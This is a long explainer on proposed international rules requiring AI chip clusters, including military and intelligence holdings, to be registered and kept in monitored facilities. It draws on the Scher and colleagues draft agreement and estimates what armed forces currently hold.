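# Consolidating AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, including chips held by armed forces and intelligence agencies

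## What does it mean to consolidate AI chips into declared facilities?

Consolidating AI chips is a proposed form of arms control in which anyone holding more than a set amount of AI computing power would have to keep it in a declared facility, which is a site that the holder's government has reported to an international technical body and opened to monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a rule. It would apply to holdings worth roughly half a million dollars or more. Few individuals own that many chips, but a university department or an army laboratory well might.

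No such agreement exists as of December 2026. The drafters wrote that the political will was missing. In August 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built to do many calculations at once, mostly the multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Well-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026), an Nvidia H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. At full load, an H100 uses roughly 1,000 watts, as much as a small microwave oven running continuously.

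No sharp line divides AI chips from other advanced processors, so Scher and colleagues use a threshold based on computing speed. The duty applies to any set of chips that passes the threshold and could be configured for AI, whatever the owner bought it for. Their examples of covered hardware include "every supercomputer".

A cluster is a set of AI chips placed or networked so that they can work on one job together. Under the draft, chips in one building count as a cluster, and so do chips in different places if the link between them carries more than 25 gigabits per second, well beyond an ordinary internet connection. The size threshold is low enough that three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, would cross it. A cluster can also be as large as OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site, which will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according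 to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Clusters are used for both training and inference. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The same chips can do either, so knowing where a data centre is reveals little about what it is being used for.

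Two units with nearly the same name cause a good deal of confusion. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and so measures the size of a job, as miles measure a journey. FLOP/s is a speed, like miles per hour. An H100-equivalent is a unit of speed too: one H100's worth, about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision (the number of binary digits the chip uses for each figure). The draft sets its threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, and the conversion from speed to job size goes like this:

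16 × 989 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Chips never sustain their rated speed for days. Scher and colleagues assume they run at half of it, but also that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which doubles the speed, so the two adjustments cancel. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about a week for a training run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft would start requiring approval. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size it would ban, is a hundred times larger and would take the same chips two years. The speed threshold exists so that anyone who stays below it can break the training limit only very slowly.

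The H100-equivalent is a convenient but imperfect unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million. Real performance can differ from these theoretical speeds. The draft therefore also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, even if it is slower.

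### Why the proposals control chips

The usual argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which compares computing hardware to uranium. Hardware has four features that the other ingredients of AI lack: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and very few firms make it. An algorithm or a trained model is a file that any number of people can download and run once a developer publishes it, whereas a chip such as Nvidia's H100 has to be manufactured and shipped.

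The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Epoch AI reports that Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory these chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. That is a lot to track, but far fewer than the number of phones or laptops.

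Although AI chips can be counted, not all of them have been. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The argument also weakens as algorithms improve, because it assumes that dangerous AI takes a lot of hardware, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why they pair the chip rule with restrictions on research.

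### Registering, moving, monitoring, limiting

It helps to distinguish four acts when discussing consolidation, because people often take the word to mean confiscation, or moving the world's chips to a few guarded compounds. Suppose a university department keeps 24 H100s in a basement, and a cloud company runs 100,000 in a purpose-built data centre.

Both owners would have to register their chips, which means reporting their locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and how they are connected.

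The department might have to move its chips to a larger data centre, where inspectors can reach many clusters in one visit. Its researchers would then log in from their desks, as cloud customers already do. The company's data centre would stay where it is. Both would still own their chips, since the draft leaves chips in private hands.

Monitoring means checking what the chips do once their location is known, without forbidding any particular use. Specialists call this chip-use verification. Inspectors might work on site, read power meters or rerun part of a computing job to see whether it matches the owner's description.

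Consolidating chips is separate from capping the size of training runs, and the level of any cap is a political choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or their verification. Among those that name a figure, the size at which training runs would be banned ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. The same registered and monitored building could operate under either cap.

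Seven of the eight proposals in the comparison include a registry of chip locations, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would consolidate chips into monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for moving chips into declared facilities. First, today's chips cannot reliably monitor themselves. An owner could decline to install the monitoring software, and inspectors cannot check chips they have not located. Citing earlier work on secure chips, Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms secure against a hostile state to take two to five years to develop, after which scattered clusters might stay where they are. Second, chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, which would help counter breakout, an attempt to finish a prohibited project before others can stop it.

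### Three tasks

Any rule of this sort requires finding the chips that already exist, tracking those that factories are still making, and checking how declared chips are used. The draft follows this division, and Koopmanschap and Barten use the same division to ask where each proposal would fail first.

Finding existing chips would begin with owners' declarations, and the hard part would be finding the chips they leave out. Public sources can help. Epoch AI estimates that its public database of large data centres covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30% to 79%. States could add sales records, legal reporting duties and national technical means (the treaty term for a country's own satellites, signals interception and other remote monitoring). They could also ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected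 site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding existing chips is the most likely of the three tasks to become unmanageable as the clusters that matter get smaller.

New chips are easier to track because they all come from a handful of factories. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list chain-of-custody records, inventory audits and inspectors inside the plants as ways to do this. An August 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, describes how to check for undeclared chips by subtracting the computing power that owners have declared from the total in chip makers' production and sales records.

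Scher and colleagues argue that finding existing chips is worth the effort because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They are replying to the objection that new production will soon dwarf the old stock. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* index, the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. But at the rate used above, ten thousand unmonitored H100s would still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, which their thresholds would ban, in a little over a day, however many newer chips were under inspection elsewhere.

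Checking declared chips is the most technical of the tasks. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break verification into smaller questions: whether the declared work happened as the owner described and produced models that meet the rules, whether it accounts for everything the known data centres did, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheat would choose the route least likely to be discovered, so a regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. Many of the devices needed for these checks do not exist yet or have had little testing. According to AI Frontiers, that matters less than it seems, because human inspectors with unrestricted access to a company's offices, logs and machines could do much of the job now.

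### Should it matter who owns the chips?

Scher and colleagues want the rule to cover every large cluster regardless of owner or purpose, partly for practical reasons. Hardware that serves a company's customers this month can train a ministry's model the next with no outward change, and a rule that treated clusters differently depending on their owner would encourage people to evade it by changing the owner on paper.

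The deeper reason is that they fear artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect to escape human control and probably to cause human extinction. On that view "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone", and a military cluster is just as dangerous as a start-up's. The case for including military chips depends heavily on this premise, because someone who wants a treaty mainly to curb careless commercial products has much less reason to insist on inspecting a defence ministry.

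The opposing view is based on the need for secrecy. Armed forces and intelligence agencies hold secrets about weapons, targets and sources that civilian owners do not, and some of these may be stored on the machines that inspectors want to examine. Baker and colleagues observe that verification methods have historically had to avoid leaking information that endangers security and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies would give up little by admitting foreign inspectors, because their secrets already leak through staff turnover and hacking. That argument is much weaker for classified sites, which are designed to prevent such leaks. Even registering these sites carries a risk, because a list of cluster locations that makes enforcement easier would also give an enemy a list of targets.

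Arms control offers a partial answer in managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that let a site hide secrets unrelated to compliance. The alternative is an exemption, a rule that leaves some chips, owners, sites or uses outside the duty. Readers of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* debated the issue on the forum LessWrong. One suggested that controls could keep significant numbers of chips out of secret sites, and that states could coerce any country that refused access to visible sites. Another replied that a classified site would not be visible, and that the national security apparatus would resist.

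## What do the published proposals require of military owners?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the fullest text of its kind, contains no exemption for armed forces or intelligence agencies. It places duties on governments, not on individual owners. Each government that joined would have to bring every covered cluster "within their jurisdiction" into a declared facility, whether the chips belonged to its defence ministry, a bank or a university.

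That duty is harder to enforce on an army, because most of the tools that Scher and colleagues list for consolidating chips suit private owners. A government can pass a reporting law, search distributors' sales records, send the police after smugglers or pay compensation for property it takes. When the army owns the chips, the government is checking on itself. Scher and colleagues accept that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own effort, so they also rely on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. They expect that even classified programmes bought most of their chips through suppliers whose records inspectors can trace.

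These provisions are easy to miss because the version Scher and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference has only the main text. The treaty articles are in the appendices of the full paper.

### Which clusters count

Article II, the list of definitions, contains the tests of speed, memory and network links described earlier. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Chips that their owner has networked to work on one job count together, regardless of connection speed.

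To compare chips that handle 8-bit numbers fairly with chips that handle 16-bit numbers, the draft multiplies a chip's speed in operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 989 trillion × 16, or 15,824 trillion. A chip that ran twice as fast but only on 8-bit numbers would get the same score.

A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips, meets the definition, as do 32 of Google's TPUv6e chips. A nuclear weapons laboratory's supercomputer could also count, even if it had never run an AI model, because the definition does not depend on what a machine is for.

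### Why the line is at 16 chips

The 16-chip threshold relies on slowing down violators. By the arithmetic given earlier, a cluster of that size would need two years to complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP.

The protection is weaker against someone who starts from a finished model. The draft also bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP, and it treats all training of models made before the agreement as post-training. The same arithmetic gives:

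10^23 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days

An army unit could keep 16 H100s without declaring them, download a strong public model, and use the chips to break this limit in under three months. That use would be illegal, but no inspector would be present to observe it.

One can also reasonably argue that the line is far too low. The largest known training runs when the draft appeared used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need roughly 2,000 years to complete a run of that size, using 16-bit numbers at half their peak speed. Such runs had not caused a catastrophe, so perhaps a treaty could allow bigger unmonitored clusters. On the same assumptions, 64 H100s would need about 50 years to match such a run even if better algorithms had cut the required computation tenfold.

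The disagreement is mostly about which training runs to prevent. Scher and colleagues want to stop runs 500 times smaller than the largest ones, because nobody can predict the scale at which training becomes dangerous and because the computing needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Raising the chip threshold to 64 would cut the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP from two years to six months. Anyone who favors banning only larger runs has good reason to raise the chip threshold too.

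Scher and colleagues also have practical reasons for the threshold. It would rarely affect hobbyists, and a much lower one would be hard to enforce. They think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Still, they say the threshold might have to drop to eight.

The choice of threshold probably matters more to military owners than to the big cloud companies. A threshold of 1,000 chips would still cover every large commercial data centre, but it would exempt clusters the size a single laboratory or headquarters might run.

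### What Article V would mean for a base

Suppose an air force keeps 300 H100s in a computer room on one of its bases. Under Article V, its government would have 120 days to list them in a register and would then have to update it at least every 90 days.

The register would go to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement day to day. Article X requires the agency to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so each country would get a list of the other's military clusters. Scher and colleagues imagine a less demanding first step, in which the two countries would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres.

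Under the consolidation plan in Appendix D of the draft, clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger, secured sites. The draft does not prevent a government from declaring a military data centre and gathering the army's smaller clusters there, but inspectors must be able to get in. It suggests that they should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If a site cannot meet the monitoring requirements, its chips must move elsewhere, so a military base that kept inspectors out could lose its chips.

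Remote access would suit a university department whose chips had moved, but it works badly for a classified system that its owner keeps off outside networks.

Once the chips were in place, the government would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of them, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors could watch the move. In an emergency, the government could transfer chips "for safety or security reasons" first and give notice as soon as practicable. Armed forces could use this exception more easily than any other part of Article V, and the draft does not define an emergency.

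Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. An intelligence agency that normally shreds its own classified hardware would therefore have to let outsiders supervise the shredding.

Under Article IV, any training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present. The developer must submit all the training code and data for review. Inspectors could not take data away, and the commentary lists classified data among the things these safeguards should protect. But a defence ministry that wanted to train a medium-sized model on intelligence reports would still have to show those reports to a rival's officials or drop the project. The technical body can grant exceptions for activities that its director considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving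 vehicles and medical technology. A military project could in principle qualify, but the United States or China could veto it.

A state withdrawing from the agreement would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them. The withdrawal article makes no exception for military clusters.

### The 120 days and the two years

Appendix D also contains a timetable, which starts with the largest clusters because they can break the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find.

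| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to train at 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

On Day 1, every owner of a covered cluster would have to report it to the national authorities. Officials and international inspectors would go straight to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from removing chips, while most of the machines kept running. By Day 10 they should be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and by Day 100 every cluster above 100. The authorities would then spend the rest of the two years tracking down clusters between 16 and 100.

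The appendix allows up to two years to register the smallest clusters, which does not fit well with Article V. Under that article, governments must locate, list and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, so a cluster of 50 chips outside a declared facility is illegal from day 121. The two-year allowance is also inconsistent with the appendix's own text, under which owners are expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100.

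The most sensible way to reconcile the dates is that owners must report within about 100 days and the authorities then have until Year 2 to find those who did not. But the appendix's table gives Year 2 for registering clusters, not searching for them, so negotiators would have to settle the point. The answer matters because a cluster of 99 H100s that stayed unregistered until the end of the second year would have time for six training runs of the banned size.

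In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues consider introducing the requirements in stages rather than all at once, but they note that this might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. They compare the staged approach to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

### Lighter inspection for sensitive sites

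The fifth paragraph of Article VII, the article on checking how chips are used, comes closest to giving armed forces special treatment. It requires the technical body to vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they visit.

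According to the commentary, Scher and colleagues had in mind intelligence agencies and militaries, which "may not want any monitoring of their data centers". Some of these data centers may exceed 16 H100-equivalents while doing work unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues hope that less invasive methods will make the agreement easier for such owners to accept. They insist that someone would still have to verify that these sites were not doing dangerous AI work, and worry that separate rules could damage the agreement if other countries thought those rules unfair.

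So the paragraph changes how inspectors would work, but not the duties to declare, register and submit to verification. It also gives defence ministries no right to lighter treatment. The technical body would choose the methods, and every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto its decisions. Each country could therefore block a lenient arrangement for the other's sites. The likely result is that the two agree to light inspection of each other's sites, while smaller countries, which have no veto, get whatever the technical body offers them.

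Another paragraph of Article VII limits how light the inspection could become. If the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about a cluster, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. A ministry would therefore increase its risk of a shutdown by letting inspectors see less. The possible methods include devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, which is hard to imagine on a working intelligence system. The draft does not state the minimum evidence that would be enough at a site with restricted access, which is probably the first thing a defence ministry would ask about.

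The commentary on Article V also considers whether AI data centres should themselves count as military sites. Scher and colleagues do not recommend this, but they write that other agreements "might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities". Another version of the passage has circulated with nearly the opposite meaning, in which other treaties might prefer to "proscribe" treating them that way. "Proscribe" is probably a slip for "prescribe", because both versions give the same reason, that data centres could pose grave security threats, and it fits the first wording much better. A treaty would need to get the word right, since military status could make a data centre easier to justify as a target and give its owner a new argument for keeping inspectors out.

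### How other proposals compare

The other seven proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared do not include consolidation. Under these proposals, a military owner would have to disclose its chips, accept devices on them or admit inspectors, but would not have to move them. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in the proposals into 34 kinds, from satellite surveillance to limits on chip production, and none of the 34 distinguishes between military and civilian owners.

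The proposals also differ in the size of cluster they would regulate. Two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, set limits on speed in FLOP/s. Dividing those limits by the speed of one H100 makes them comparable with the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Prohibited above |
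|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | No limit on cluster size |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest for small clusters and the most permissive for large ones. If an army had 50 H100s, only that draft would cover them. If it had 20,000, the draft would let the cluster run under inspection, Aguirre's plan would require a licence, and the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would rule the cluster out. A military owner that cared about secrecy might prefer Aguirre's plan or *A Narrow Path*, while one that cared about scale might prefer the draft by Scher and colleagues.

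Another approach is to control the chips themselves more than the buildings that house them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a registry of what chip makers produce and sell, and chain-of-custody records of who holds each chip afterwards, where it moves and what the holder says it is for. Koopmanschap and Barten do not count this as a registry of chip locations, although the custody records would contain much of the same information. The categories refer to "entities and facilities" that possess the chips, which is broad enough to include an army.

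Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe offline licensing, in which a chip would stop or slow down after using up a set budget of FLOP, until an outside authority issued a new licence. The licence could arrive on a physical device, so the method works even on computers with no outside connection. This is attractive for classified sites because inspectors would not have to look at the work, but an international body could halt a military system by declining to renew its licence. The version that could be ready soonest, within about a year, relies on firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that well-resourced actors might tamper with it, and a major power's armed forces are among the best-resourced actors.

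The scheme closest to consolidation is an older one, sketched in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). States would report every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation. They would have to keep data-centre-quality chips in factories, data centres, storage sites or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. The sketch has no exemption by owner and no minimum cluster size, so a chip installed permanently in a command vehicle would seem to break the rule. However, it would not require anyone to merge small data centres into larger ones. Baker explicitly did not recommend the scheme, but used it to show that methods that had worked in nuclear arms control could also keep track of AI chips. In response to the worry that states would refuse to reveal sensitive sites, he pointed out that the United States and the Soviet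 Union had agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

In Baker's sketch, inspectors would check the register by sampling. They would pick serial numbers at random, and the operator would have to produce those chips. The number of chips to examine each year is

F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number a cheat would need to divert or tamper with, p is the desired chance of catching at least one of them, and F is how many times a year inspectors repeat the exercise. Take the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, a violation that needs 10,000 of them, and one round of checks a year. Inspectors would have to examine only about 4,600 chips for a 90% chance of finding a bad one.

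Random sampling takes little effort because inspectors can check a few chips when any chip on the register might be picked. It cannot find chips that a state never registered, and if a state could exclude its military chips from the sample, checking the others would reveal nothing about the military ones.

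## How much AI computing do armed forces and intelligence agencies hold, and where?

No government publishes a full count of the AI chips its armed forces and intelligence agencies hold. The public record consists of a few machine specifications, budget requests and contract announcements, most of them American. These suggest that government-owned AI clusters are small by commercial standards. But armed forces also use company-owned computing, and the amount may be much larger.

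For the United States, it helps to distinguish between clusters the government owns, classified cloud regions that companies build and run, commercial data centres on leased military land, and commercial AI models running on classified networks.

### Clusters the government owns

In July 2026 the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, inaugurated an Nvidia machine with 72 AI chips. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NVIDIA DGX GB300* lists its peak 8-bit speed as 360,000 trillion FLOP/s. An H100 manages 1,979 trillion at the same precision, so the conversion is simple:

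360,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

That is 11 times the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At the rate used earlier, the machine could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about 64 days. The school's planned uses include training large models on operational data and adapting language models for naval planning and intelligence.

Seck (2026), in *Military’s largest supercomputer is now live at Navy base*, called it the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer. The school claims only that it is the first of its model in the American military. The ranking also depends on the arithmetic, because these chips are fastest on the short numbers that AI uses, while supercomputer rankings normally use 64-bit numbers. (The nuclear-weapons laboratories, which have far larger machines, belong to the Department of Energy.)

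It is hard to say who owns even this machine. Nvidia donated it to the school's foundation, which installed it on the base. The school manages it and shares it with other government bodies and approved companies.

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has other clusters. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes them as "fragmented, disconnected" and bought ad hoc, but gives no count. That suggests many small clusters and no giant one, though the department was asking Congress for $46 billion to replace the current arrangements and so had a reason to make them sound poor.

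Intelligence agencies disclose less. One of the few useful figures dates from 2012, when the journalist James Bamford reported in *Wired* that the National Security Agency's new data centre in Utah would need 65 megawatts. By the conversion explained below, that could power about 65,000 H100-equivalents if the agency gave all of it to current AI chips. The agency built the site mainly to store and process intercepted data, so this figure is an upper limit on what the building could hold, not an estimate of what it does hold.

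### The AI Arsenal plan

The department wants to replace its scattered clusters with a planned network called the AI Arsenal. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee how big the sites would be, in megawatts (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

The Monterey machine's power draw gives a rate for converting megawatts to H100-equivalents. Its computing parts draw about 135 kilowatts at peak. That is 0.74 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or about 1,350 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Cooling and other equipment also need power, so 1,000 per megawatt is a reasonable round number.

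| Planned site | Power | H100-equivalents (rough) | Time to train at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| National centre | 100 MW or more | 100,000 or more | 2.8 hours or less |
| Regional centre | 10 MW or more | 10,000 or more | 1.2 days or less |
| Movable unit | Up to 1 MW | Up to 1,000 | 12 days or more |

Stanley said the national centres would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. The regional centres would adapt models for military commands and intelligence agencies. The department therefore plans to do what the strictest treaty proposals would stop, at sites thousands of times over the draft's threshold.

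Of the $46 billion requested, $29.5 billion would pay for secure data centres at several sites and what the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) calls an "initial fleet" of GPUs. The other $16.5 billion would go to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks. Neither document gives a chip count for the plan.

The $32 billion Stargate Abilene site provides a rough estimate of how much computing the money would buy. Its builders designed it for about 1.2 gigawatts, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the rate above, which comes to about $27,000 each, buildings included. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The department would probably get fewer, because hardened buildings cleared for top-secret intelligence cost more than ordinary ones.

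Congress may never approve the $46 billion, all of which depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. After the November 2026 elections, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reported that such a bill was probably no longer an option. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion package containing the request was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026). Senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary budget, with missile defence, drones and munitions as priorities, but it is unclear whether any of that would pay for AI data centres.

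### Classified clouds that companies run

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a company operates as one service. A classified region works the same way for its users, but the company keeps it off the public internet and staffs it with people who hold security clearances. The company owns the machines, and agencies pay to use them.

The CIA signed a $600 million deal with Amazon for cloud services in 2013. In December 2022 the Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared contract, worth up to $9 billion, for cloud services at every level of classification. These sums are a poor guide to the number of AI chips involved, because they also cover storage, software and ordinary computing.

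In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the American government, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with construction to begin in 2026. That is roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole $29.5 billion request would buy. Not all of it would serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies, because the total includes GovCloud, which hosts unclassified work for civilian agencies and contractors. But if defence and intelligence customers used even a tenth of the new capacity, they would have 130,000 Amazon-owned H100-equivalents, about 700 times the capacity of the Monterey machine.

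### Commercial data centres on military land

A data centre can also be on a military base without doing military work. When Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, presented the department's AI strategy in January 2026, he said the department would build data centres on military land and draw on "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital", according to an official report republished by Air University. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) promised its forces "the full benefit of America's AI compute resources".

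In November 2026 the Army offered developers long leases on nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. It wants commercial data centres and will consider only those that come with their own power plants (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). A developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails (Udinmwen, 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*), so the Army may value the electricity as much as the computing.

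The Army has only just asked for proposals, so there are no chips to count under this offer yet. The leases would still matter to a treaty, because inspectors would need access to an army base to see the chips, even if the developer owned them all and rented them to ordinary businesses. A treaty that exempted military sites would also exempt these data centres unless its drafters worded the exemption carefully.

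### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services would deploy their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", and Oracle joined later that day. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more sensitive systems. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details.

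These agreements cover models and services more than buildings. A company can install a model on the department's own servers or on servers in a classified cloud region. The announcement said the companies would "provide resources" for deployment, but it did not give the number of chips the models would use or say who would own the chips.

It did include some figures for GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform: over 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. These allow a rough estimate of the chips behind it. Suppose there were 50 million prompts, that each involved 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of reading and writing, and that the model used 100 billion parameters for each token. A model needs about two operations per parameter per token, so:

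50 million × 3,000 × 200 billion ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

3 × 10^22 FLOP ÷ 13 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Chips often run far below their rated speed when answering questions. At a tenth of the H100's rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the load would keep about 23 H100s busy. Peak hours would need several times more, and AI agents, which may call a model dozens of times per task, could raise the total much more. Even so, a million people using chatbots does not imply a giant military cluster. Demand has probably grown since then, because the department added Grok and ChatGPT to the platform in August, alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

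### China

Public evidence on the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes mainly from procurement notices, which show what some units tried to buy, not what the whole army owns. In 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 individual AI chips in public PLA purchase records from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. If every one had been an Nvidia A100, the best AI chip Nvidia sold in 2020, the total would have been about 31 H100-equivalents.

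Reuters found similarly small orders in January 2024, after the United States had banned the sale of such chips to China. A PLA body in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and, a few months later, one H100. Together, the four chips amount to about two H100-equivalents.

The PLA may have more AI computing than this evidence suggests, because armies do not advertise their most secret purchases and many of the chips smuggled into China have unknown owners. The PLA can also use computers owned by others. The Georgetown centre later studied almost 2,900 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found more than 1,500 winning organisations, including private companies, universities and state arms makers. A company that sells the PLA a finished model or an analysis service may do all the training on its own chips.

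State laboratories make it even harder to separate military from civilian computing. The National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the PLA, designed the Tianhe supercomputers, but civilian national computing centres in Tianjin and Guangzhou house them. Stanley told Congress that experts estimated the Chinese state had put $150 billion to $300 billion into energy and computing for AI. He did not say how much of it was military, and he was arguing for a bigger American budget.

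### Other states

Elsewhere, too, officials announce contracts more often than chip counts. Australia said in July 2024 that it would spend at least A$2 billion over a decade on a top-secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies, which Amazon would build across three data centres. If all of that money went on AI data centres, it would buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's cost per chip. Surely only part of it will. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google for a secure cloud in September 2025, which would buy at most about 20,000 H100-equivalents at the same cost per chip.

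France has chosen to own more of its hardware. Its armed forces ministry opened Asgard, a classified supercomputer for AI, near Paris in September 2025. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the telecoms company Orange built it, but the ministry runs it.

### Are military holdings small?

The clusters that governments own are probably small compared with private ones. Abilene alone will have several thousand times the capacity of the Monterey machine. Stanley said private companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so even the full $46 billion request would be about a ninth of that.

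A large secret cluster is still possible because the United States could afford one. At Abilene's cost per H100-equivalent, 100,000 of them would cost $2.7 billion, and the United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in 2024. The department's habit of turning to industry when it needs computing quickly makes such a cluster less likely. Stanley said the department would use companies' existing capacity while it built its own, to avoid waiting three to five years for new sites.

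If Congress pays for the AI Arsenal, the department could quickly go from scattered clusters to the equivalent of one of the largest commercial sites. Otherwise, the share of the world's AI computing that it owns will probably shrink, because companies are adding capacity so fast. The military could still use more computing by renting chips.

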